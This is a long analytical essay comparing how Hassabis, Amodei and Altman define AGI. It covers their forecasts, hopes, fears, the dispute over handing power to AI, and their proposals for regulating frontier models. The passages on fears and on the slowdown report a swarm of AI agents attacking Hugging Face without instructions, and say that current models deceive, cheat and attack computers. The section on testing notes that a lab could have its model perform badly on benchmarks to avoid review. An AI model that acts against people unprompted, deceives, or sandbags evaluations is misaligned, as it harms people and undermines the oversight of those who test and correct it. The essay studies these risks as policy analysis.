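In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis defines AGI as a system that has "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". He uses the brain as his standard because it is the only known example of general intelligence. Under this definition, a single large gap disqualifies a system, however well it does elsewhere. In interviews he has named several gaps in current models: they perform unevenly, do not keep learning after training, plan poorly over long periods and rarely come up with a question worth asking. In February 2026 he suggested testing for AGI by training a model only on what people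 knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". He defined it in 2024 and repeated the definition in January 2026. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives it these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
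- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, such as video, a keyboard and the internet, with more skill than the most capable people.
- It can work alone for hours, days or weeks on a task, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its owner can run millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.
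- The copies can work on separate tasks or cooperate on one.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The last two properties concern number and speed rather than ability. One machine as good as a Nobel laureate would be very useful, but millions of them could change the balance of power between countries, which helps to explain why he writes so much about national security.

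OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is closer to something an economist could measure, but what counts as most of the valuable work changes over time, because when machines take over a task, its price usually falls and it makes up less of the economy's valuable work. The charter also doesn't specify whether physical work counts.

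Altman has since used looser wording. At the start of 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was turning to superintelligence. UNN reported the shift at the time in *OpenAI is changing course*. A month later he called AGI a "weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. A system could meet that description without outperforming people at most work. In August 2025 he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", and in December he said that it had more or less gone "whooshing by". When OpenAI announced its Astra model in September 2026, Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026).

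For years OpenAI also had a contractual reason to be careful with the term "AGI". Its 2019 deal excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence, so Microsoft could have lost a great deal if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Altman said in a note to his February 2025 essay that he was not reinterpreting the agreement with Microsoft. That October the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

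### A system that proves theorems but cannot learn a job

Suppose a lab builds a system that can prove theorems no mathematician has proved, but cannot learn a new job from experience. An insurance company uses it to assess claims. It reads the manual and does well on the first day. Six months later it still misjudges the same kind of awkward claim, because nothing that happens at work changes the system itself. Staff can write notes for it to read each morning, but it does not develop the judgement a new employee would have by then.

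Current models have some of this unevenness. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* in November 2026 that Claude and a mathematician, Levent Alpöge, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This makes a logical error unlikely, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture. Altman described a weakness in December 2025, when he said that models could not notice something they were bad at and go and learn it.

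The imagined system is not AGI by Hassabis's definition, because it lacks the brain's ability to learn from experience. He would count its theorems in its favour, but would also ask whether it had thought of the conjectures itself.

Whether the system would meet Amodei's definition is less clear. Theorem-proving is only one of his examples of intelligence, so the system would have to be just as good in most other fields. But he does not list learning on the job as a requirement, and he has argued that broad training and the ability to read a very large amount of material at once might substitute for it. The system would fail his test only if its inability to learn stopped it from completing long tasks or matching the best people at their work, which the insurance example suggests would sometimes happen.

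The charter's definition depends only on results. A system that its developers retrained for each occupation until it outperformed people at most paid work would be AGI, even if it never learned anything by itself. But if most jobs require knowledge that workers can pick up only by doing them, a system that couldn't learn by itself would not meet the definition. Altman's 2025 description is the easiest to satisfy. A system that proved theorems and did well in law, programming and medicine would probably qualify.

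### What they have forecast

Hassabis's forecast dates for AGI moved closer between 2025 and 2026. Altman has increasingly given dates for superintelligence or automated research instead of AGI. Amodei has been the most specific of the three, so his errors are easier to find. The table includes Amodei's June 2025 remark that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, quoted in tportal's *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju*, and his September 2026 warning about swarms of AI agents, from Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). It also includes the research forecast that Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) described as OpenAI's internal belief.

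| Date | Who | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Hassabis | AGI might be a few years away, perhaps within a decade | Open until 2033 |
| May 2023 | Altman, with Brockman and Sutskever | AI could exceed experts in most fields within ten years | Open until 2033 |
| August 2023 | Amodei | In two or three years, a model could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Broadly right |
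| September 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days" | Open; 3,000 days would end in December 2032 |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or take much longer | Has not clearly arrived |
| January 2025 | Altman | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Partly right |
| March 2025 | Hassabis | AGI in five to ten years | Open until 2035 |
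| March 2025 | Amodei | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it in twelve | Too early |
| June 2025 | Altman | Systems that work out new insights will probably arrive in 2026, and robots that do real-world tasks may arrive in 2027 | First part looks right; second part open |
| June 2025 | Amodei | AI could fundamentally change the world within two years | Open until June 2027 |
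| January 2026, Davos | Hassabis | About a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade | Open |
| January 2026, Davos | Amodei | Models may do most or all of a software engineer's work in six to twelve months | Open until January 2027 |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further | Open |
| February 2026 | Altman | Early versions of true superintelligence may be a couple of years away | Open |
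| June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki | AI may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its researchers | Open |
| July 2026 | Hassabis | AGI is "probably only a few short years away" | Open |
| September 2026 | Amodei | In six to twelve months, a swarm of more capable, misaligned agents could take over the whole internet | Open; the period starts in March 2027 |

Hassabis wrote in August 2026 that he felt AGI was "close at hand", according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Press reports that year said he expected it in two to three years. At Davos in January he had been more cautious than Amodei. He argued there that AI would automate programming and mathematics sooner than the natural sciences, because a computer can check a program or a proof immediately, while a chemist has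 to run an experiment.

Amodei's clearest miss is his forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, which was right about the direction but too early. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest. The following month he said this was already true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, but his forecast had been about code in general. According to BOL News' *Anthropic chief rejects giving AI control over human lives*, Anthropic's prospectus put Claude's share of contributions to the company's codebase at more than 90% in September 2026. That was a year after his deadline, and at a company with strong reason to use Claude as much as it can.

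Amodei's Davos forecast had a month left at the start of December. The figure from Anthropic does not settle whether the forecast was correct, because writing code is only part of a software engineer's work, which also includes deciding what to build and taking responsibility when it breaks. Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman dice che OpenAI non vuole sostituirci con l'AI* notes that Amodei has repeatedly said AI would write almost all code in six to twelve months. A forecast whose date keeps moving later deserves less trust than one with a fixed date.

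Even Amodei seems not to have thought that powerful AI had arrived by 30 November 2026, when he wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor. Millions of copies of a programmer better than any person could presumably do that. The absence of powerful AI does not prove him wrong, because he said only that it *could* arrive in 2026.

Altman's record is also mixed. Coding agents came into wide use in 2025, but it is hard to show that they materially changed the output of companies outside the software industry. The series of new mathematical results in autumn 2026 supports his forecast about new insights. These cases are too few to score anyone, but the men have been better at predicting what models can do than at predicting how quickly workplaces will change.

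### Do the forecasts serve fundraising?

Critics say that forecasts of rapid progress attract investors, and that warnings of disaster advertise a product's power and encourage rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

Altman's essay of February 2025 is good evidence for the charge about investors. It appeared soon after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek had caused technology shares to fall, and The Decoder called it "a soothing pill for investors". The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all* sets out the essay's three economic claims. The first is that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources spent on training and running it. The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. The third is that the economic value of each equal step in intelligence rises faster than exponentially. Altman concluded that he saw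 no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop. But as with the scaling laws, each equal step costs a constant multiple of the one before, so the spending makes sense only if the third claim is true, and that claim has the least evidence.

Critics of Amodei concentrate on his warnings. He published his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, while preparing to sell shares in Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic's October prospectus described a delay in training its next model as a risk to investors, and that after the listing the company presented the delay as responsible conduct. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the second announcement. The blogger concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

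David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Jack Clark in 2025 of "regulatory capture" based on "fear-mongering". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation. Sacks repeated the charge against Amodei's proposals in November 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article. He argued that a big lab could absorb the fixed costs of the proposed rules, but the many firms that build small custom models could not. He also asked why labs that want to slow down do not simply do so, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*.

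The best reply to the charge of insincerity comes from people with nothing to gain. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares vested, so he no longer benefited from a higher valuation. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he says that executives express more fear in private than they do to the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making its models safe, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger still worked for the company, but such a public estimate is unlikely to help sell its shares. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", although he thought Sacks might prove right about how slowly the technology would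 advance.

Hassabis does not have to raise money from outside investors to run Google DeepMind, yet his forecasts have moved in the same direction as Altman's and Amodei's. He is not entirely disinterested, because Alphabet has shareholders and his drug company raises money of its own. But if fundraising fully explained the forecasts, he should sound much more cautious than he does.

Sincere people can still be wrong in ways that benefit them. Someone who expects AGI soon is more likely to found an AI company, and investors are more likely to back the founder who expects it soonest. As a result, the chief executives of AI companies could be honest and still forecast AGI too early on average. The missed forecast about code fits this explanation, but it also fits ordinary overconfidence.

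Press coverage also makes the forecasts sound more certain. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented Amodei's January essay as a warning of imminent danger to civilisation. But in the essay, Amodei says he does not mean to communicate certainty "or even likelihood", and that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines.

### What they want it for

Amodei has described his hopes in the most detail. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), he argues that powerful AI could compress a century of progress into five to ten years. He discusses biology, neuroscience, economic development, governance and the meaning people find in work. He hopes for cures for most diseases and much longer lives. He accepts that some obstacles would remain, because cells take time to grow, trials take time to run, and people may reject or restrict new treatments. Allowing for these limits, he guesses that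 biological research might move about ten times as fast.

Altman talks more about access than about particular discoveries. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. OpenAI's goals of June 2026 include giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) justifies the company's huge spending on computing by saying that cheap AI in everyone's hands would let people create wealth and raise their quality of life. He also argued against building a single superintelligence in a podcast that October, which Parekh (2026) discusses in *AI*.

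Altman acknowledges that wide access is risky, because a model that helps a million people do biology might also help one of them make a pathogen. He proposes that society prepare defences that work against any pathogen, and says OpenAI may sometimes have to give users less freedom for the sake of safety. But in October 2026 he also told Politico that the world should accept some harm from AI because of its benefits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*.

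Hassabis mainly wants to use AGI for science, as he has since he founded DeepMind. In his July essay, he mentions drugs, clean energy and new materials, and predicts a change perhaps ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He hopes resources might eventually stop limiting human progress. He says little about how people would share this abundance, except that they may need new economic models.

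Altman and Amodei disagree about jobs. Altman expects people to find new and perhaps more satisfying work, and thinks the most alarming predictions are probably exaggerated in the long run. Amodei believes the economy could grow by 10–20% a year while many people struggle to find a useful place in it, according to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*. In the past, workers who lost one kind of job could move to another that machines did not yet do. Amodei doubts that workers will be able to do this as easily when AI improves quickly at most mental tasks at once.

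### What they fear most

*The Adolescence of Technology* numbers five groups of risks, though Amodei does not claim that the order is one of severity:

1. AI systems act against people on their own initiative.
2. Individuals or small groups use AI to cause mass destruction.
3. Governments or other powerful organisations, including AI companies, use it to seize or keep control.
4. AI takes people's jobs and concentrates wealth.
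5. Rapid change causes indirect harms that nobody has anticipated.

Of the ways AI could be used for destruction, biological weapons worry him most. Few people now have both the skill to make such a weapon and the desire to use it, but a capable model could help someone who wants to use one and lacks the skill to make it.

Amodei thinks training produces complicated behaviour that developers do not fully understand, and that some of it could be dangerous. He rejects both the argument that any capable AI system will inevitably seek power and the assurance that models simply do what their developers tell them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz finds Amodei's essay weakest where Amodei criticises people more worried than he is. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei treats their arguments unfairly and then accepts the race to build the technology as unavoidable.

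In January, Amodei wanted stronger evidence of imminent danger before he would support drastic measures. By September he thought he had enough evidence to call for a slowdown. His reasons were that AI systems were helping to speed up the development of their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July without instructions to do so. He admitted that similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic. The attack showed that agents could pursue a harmful goal together without their developers noticing, though it did not show that extinction was likely.

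Altman ranked his fears more explicitly on 14 September 2026, in posts quoted in ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026). He put losing control of the future to AI first, and "too much concentration of power" second. He had used the same order in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wanted developers to solve alignment (making AI reliably act on what people want) before they made superintelligence cheap and widely available. *Our principles* instead opens with the danger of power in a few hands, and deals with new risks from AI in its fourth principle. Altman may have been writing for different audiences, or the events of the summer may have changed his mind.

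Altman's two fears require different remedies. The danger of concentrated power is a reason to give many people access to powerful AI, while the danger of losing control is a reason to build fewer systems and guard them better. He calls the course between them "a narrow middle path". Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) notes that he included one lab gaining too much power among his examples, two days after Amodei published his plan for a slowdown.

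Hassabis writes that frontier models already threaten cybersecurity, that nuclear and biological risks may follow soon, and that the problem of controlling AI that improves itself is "on the horizon". He blames commercial and geopolitical competition for pushing development ahead of scientific understanding, and believes researchers can solve the technical problems if they have time. He does not name concentrated power as a danger in the essay. This omission is striking because he spent six years trying to stop one corporation from controlling his lab, though he is now a senior executive there.

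### The dispute over handover

The leaders' hopes depend on AI doing much more of the world's work, which raises the question of when it would also start to govern. Critics use the term "handover" for the gradual transfer of society's major decisions from people to AI. In mid-November 2026 Altman said he and Brockman strongly disagreed with the idea, according to Business Today. He warned that a transfer might be accidental as well as deliberate, and that companies would have to account for competitive pressure. Musk has long predicted that people would become like pet Labradors to superintelligent machines, and Altman said he did not want to be a Labrador. He said a future in which AI cured cancer but left people without a voice would be "a terrible sales pitch".

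Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, made a similar statement on 22 November. Neither he nor Altman named Anthropic, but on 25 November Axios described their remarks as a response to a common view inside the company. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises Axios's claim that some employees close to Amodei had come to agree that people will and should hand over authority to AI safely rather than fight to keep it. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Axios also described an old slide about Anthropic's products with a vision of a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

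All of these reports rely on Axios and its anonymous sources, so they do not confirm one another. Some Anthropic employees may well hold the view, but nobody has shown how many do or that the company has adopted it. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the article's phrase "top AI executives" largely stands for a message OpenAI often spreads. The closest support he found in Amodei's public record was a slide from 2023. He doubts the company fully approved it, and Amodei did not write it as a statement of his own views.

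Axios cited something Amodei had written, but Altman did not. HeadTopics' *Anthropic創設者がAI統治に関するAxios報道を反論 人間による制御の重要性を強調*, a Japanese summary, identifies two sources for the claim about Amodei's views. The first is a February 2026 interview with the New York Times, in which he was open to letting AI make some decisions that affect people's lives and safety. The second is a passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* about how people might live once AI can do almost any job more cheaply.

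Amodei begins with a universal basic income, which he thinks would be only a small part of the answer. He then imagines an economy of AI systems that would give people resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", a judgement ultimately based on human values. He also considers other possibilities, including that people might remain economically useful. He says that every option has many possible problems, and that people may have to fight to prevent exploitative or dystopian outcomes. In context, this is speculation and not a plan, but Axios did not invent the idea. Machines that decide what each person receives would hold a great deal of political power, and Amodei did not rule that out.

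An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had consistently supported human supervision and that the company trains Claude to preserve it. Amodei replied the same day in a post on X. He called the claim that he wants to "surrender human free will" absurd. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always claimed it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, people should not give up self-government for efficiency. He applied the same argument to government by AI.

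Amodei then distinguished AI that governs from AI that does tasks. He often favours AI that drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes a whole program, but he gave four reasons for caution. AI that builds its successors too independently may improve faster than people can control. Automating whole jobs may put too many people out of work at once. Researchers may not be able to trust safety research done by AI. People may also prefer to do some things themselves. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he would divide decisions about such uses among governments, society, companies and individuals, depending on the use. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

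The distinction works for clear cases such as driving a car, which is not governing, and making laws, which is. It is less helpful for systems that decide who gets a loan, which patients a hospital treats first or whether a regulator approves a drug. A government could hand over each of these as a separate task, for good reasons, and end up with officials who no longer understand the decisions they sign. An OpenAI researcher who writes as roon says companies similarly tend to give more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal.

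This objection applies to Altman as much as to Amodei. OpenAI wants to build an automated researcher, and Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude speeds up work on the next. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that people's long-term role would be "deciding what is worth doing", which is close to Amodei's position. Mowshowitz concludes that the labs have no plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence and that the only alternative he knows of is not to build it.

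On 30 November Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that people must always control AI. On the same day, Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding, and proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI systems may become (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). If Altman and Brockman are right, keeping AI out of government would not be enough, because people could lose control of a system that was only doing the tasks they had given it.

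## What rules do they ask governments and one another to accept?

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models and withdraw the licence of any company that broke its safety rules. Six days later OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with Brockman and Sutskever, proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The authority would audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict how developers released the results. Projects below that level would need no licence. Two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI, the Washington Post reported.

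Amodei moved the other way. In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans. Anthropic's first letter, in July, asked for amendments, chiefly so that the state could not penalise a developer before any harm had happened. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. The governor vetoed it. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that he had feared a law written too early would target the wrong risks, and that companies might then spend 95% of their compliance effort on requirements that hardly mattered. In 2025 he opposed a Republican plan to ban state AI laws for ten years, but asked Congress only to make developers disclose how they test their models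 and how they reduce the risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

In October 2023 Hassabis told the Guardian that he would like an equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for AI safety research, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to audit models. He was still calling for internationally agreed rules in 2025, as Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation* noted, but his 2026 plan begins with an American body.

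### Three plans in five weeks

Amodei published his plan on 10 June 2026, Altman on 1 July and Hassabis on 14 July. Each modeled his plan on an existing regulator.

| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | IAEA and international aviation standards |
| Who tests | A government agency, or private evaluators the government authorises | A new standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Technical experts in an international forum |
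| What triggers a test | Computing power used in training, plus the developer's size | Scores on benchmarks chosen by the body | No threshold reported |
| Who can block | The government | Nobody at first; later, a model that fails cannot enter the US market | The forum could withhold access to models and markets |
| Who pays | Not specified in his essay | Mostly the industry | No source reported |
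| Abroad | A coalition of democracies with compatible rules | Covers foreign models released in the US; may lead to shared standards | The forum is international from the start |

Suppose a lab finishes a model that can find unknown flaws in hospital and power station software and write working attacks for untrained users. The lab wants to release it in six weeks. What happens next depends on whose plan is in force.

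### Amodei's aviation regulator

Amodei wants the government to have power over frontier models similar to the FAA's power over aircraft. The FAA must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, and can ground the aircraft later if it proves unsafe.

The legislative proposal that accompanied his essay (Anthropic, 2026) covers only developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing condition is not very demanding, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice that much computing. The financial condition would exempt most smaller companies, including any that built something dangerous cheaply. Anthropic concedes that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense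 later.

The lab with the imaginary model is large, so it must submit the model to an outside evaluator. The evaluator examines four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the first three risks worse. It confirms that the model can write the attacks, and the government blocks the release. The lab might then add safeguards and try again. If attackers got around those safeguards after a release, the lab would have to report the incident promptly, and the government could reverse the release.

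Such a power could be abused. Amodei says the law must confine it to the four risks and protect companies from political favouritism, but his essay does not explain how. The danger is real, because the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor resigned after about three months, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*

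Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that would share chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, and coordinate safety rules so that companies don't face conflicting requirements. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards.

Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI thought the plan regulated the wrong stage. *Alex Amadori's Shortform* argues that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not only its deployment. If only deployment is restricted, the imaginary lab that failed the test might still keep its model and use it in-house to write a successor. Amodei did not deal with that possibility properly until November.

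### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis proposes a standards body for AI similar to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it. The AI body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis wants the industry to pay for the body because it would need staff whom the labs would otherwise hire and a lot of computing power.

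Under this plan, a model counts as "Frontier-class" if it scores highly enough on benchmarks that the body sets and regularly updates. This could catch a cheap but dangerous model that Anthropic's thresholds would miss. But no one would know whether the rules apply until someone ran the benchmarks, and a lab that wanted to avoid review would have a reason to make its model perform badly on them.

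Under Hassabis's proposal, the lab with the imaginary model would hand it over up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a lab could submit a model a week before launch and still comply, although Kahn describes the period as "at least" 30 days. The body and the national laboratories would find that the model can write attacks. The scheme would be voluntary at first, so the lab could release the model anyway or decline to submit it. Once the tests proved reliable, Hassabis would make passing them a condition of release in the United States, whether the model was American or foreign, open or closed. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the risks became serious enough.

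According to Kahn, Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the plan, Altman called it "thoughtful", and Musk thought it a good starting point. David Sacks, who has generally opposed licensing, preferred the plan to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, which would put the new body under the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing it.

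Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research group, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews but wanted a precise timetable for making them mandatory. He has good reason to want one, because Hassabis says that mandatory rules "could quickly follow" once the tests work but sets no date and does not say who would decide.

FINRA's record is also discouraging. Its former head of enforcement has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in disputes with brokers, examined the first year FINRA could publicly label brokerages as high-risk. SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label, but FINRA had not applied it to any.

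Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding with the credit-rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral money would fund the work of defining what counts as safe. They would also tie the companies' funding to guaranteed access, including to models a lab uses only internally. Two of the three are former senior government AI advisers. The paper also warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, a problem FINRA never had. In the imaginary case, the body's files would contain working attacks on hospitals.

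The plan's reach abroad depends on the size of the American market. A foreign company that wanted American customers would have to pass the tests. But Kahn points out that a foreign army that built the imaginary model for its own use would have no reason to submit it for testing.

### Altman's international forum

In February 2026 Altman again invoked the IAEA, telling a summit in India that the world might need something like it for AI, able to respond rapidly as circumstances change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). On 17 June he proposed a forum to the leaders of the G7 group of large democracies over lunch at their summit in France, which Hassabis also attended. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that countries and companies were "coalescing" around the idea, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).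 Lehane lobbies for OpenAI as its head of global affairs, so he had an interest in saying the proposal was gaining support.

Altman then set out the plan in the Financial Times. The United States would lead the forum, which would include government representatives and independent technical experts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would set standards, analyse models' capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Axios describes access to models and markets as the forum's leverage.

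That leverage would work well on a country that wants frontier models and has none. It would do less to stop the lab in the example, which has already built one. The forum's experts could call the model dangerous and members could close their markets to it, but the United States would need its own law to stop the release at home. OpenAI had published ideas for domestic rules in early June, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the evaluator they propose cannot block deployment. Altman's combined proposals would therefore put the most international pressure on a developer but give the least power to stop an American one. This is consistent with his 2025 objection to prior approval.

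The IAEA comparison has limits too. The agency can inspect nuclear plants because governments have signed treaties that allow it, and because enriching uranium takes large, conspicuous facilities. In 2023 OpenAI suggested that inspectors could track computing power and energy use in the same way. This might work while the largest models are being trained, but a finished model would be much harder to track once someone had copied it.

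*G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*, a July commentary from Brookings, recommended that governments accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society help set the standards and someone can enforce them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of their regulator or shape its rules to keep out competitors. Axios notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require, while start-ups and open-source developers mostly do not.

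The plans address this by exempting small developers. Anthropic's financial threshold excludes most start-ups, and Hassabis's plan exempts any model below the frontier, including those from universities. OpenAI's 2023 proposal also exempted smaller projects. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to reduce the burden on young companies that do not work at the frontier. Most firms that build small custom models would not have to comply, so Sacks's complaint that compliance costs would hurt them has little force against these plans.

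Critics answer that the exemption protects a company only while it stays small. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that if rules apply only to labs with "armies of lawyers", those labs will write the rules and keep others out. Crossing the threshold would bring new costs, but a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can probably afford an audit.

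Developers who publish their models for anyone to download have a stronger complaint. Nobody can withdraw a model once others have copied it, so a regulator that relied on withdrawing dangerous models would have to be much stricter with open ones from the start. That would favour the three labs, whose most capable models are closed.

The charge is also stronger when it concerns who writes the tests. Hassabis would have the standards body develop its first evaluations in consultation with the frontier labs, until it had the expertise to create secret tests of its own. The labs would therefore help write their own tests while the body's practices were still taking shape. Amodei's plan is less open to this objection because the government would make the final decision. It is odd that Sacks, who accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, prefers the plan that the big labs could more easily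 capture.

None of this proves that the proposals are meant to exclude rivals. Amodei's rules could stop Anthropic from selling its best product, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that they went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. A company that wanted only protection from competitors could have asked for rules that restricted its own business less.

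### Amodei's call to slow down

The June and July plans mostly concerned the weeks before a release. In September, after the Hugging Face attack and that summer's faster progress, Amodei asked the industry to slow development of more capable models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that the pause some campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because the models were too weak to show the problems that worried people and nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them. He believes one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, though he does not want to halt training.

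He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

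Embedded evaluators matter most to the plan because they let outsiders verify the other promises. They would check whether a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they are trained. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. An evaluator who sees a model only before its release might learn that it can attack a hospital, while one who works inside the company might learn months earlier that the model was developing that ability, or that managers had ignored a warning.

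Anthropic committed to the first step on its own but could not take the second alone. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Competition law is one obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, and promised that OpenAI would let evaluators in too. Musk and Hassabis also supported the essay, but Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions a matching pledge only from Altman.

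Governments were less receptive. Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep China out of global governance. That suspicion had some basis, since Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while denying it advanced chips. Alberto concluded that the slowdown would not happen.

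### From a pledge to a proposed law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, asks for legislation built on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a link between progress in capabilities and in safety.

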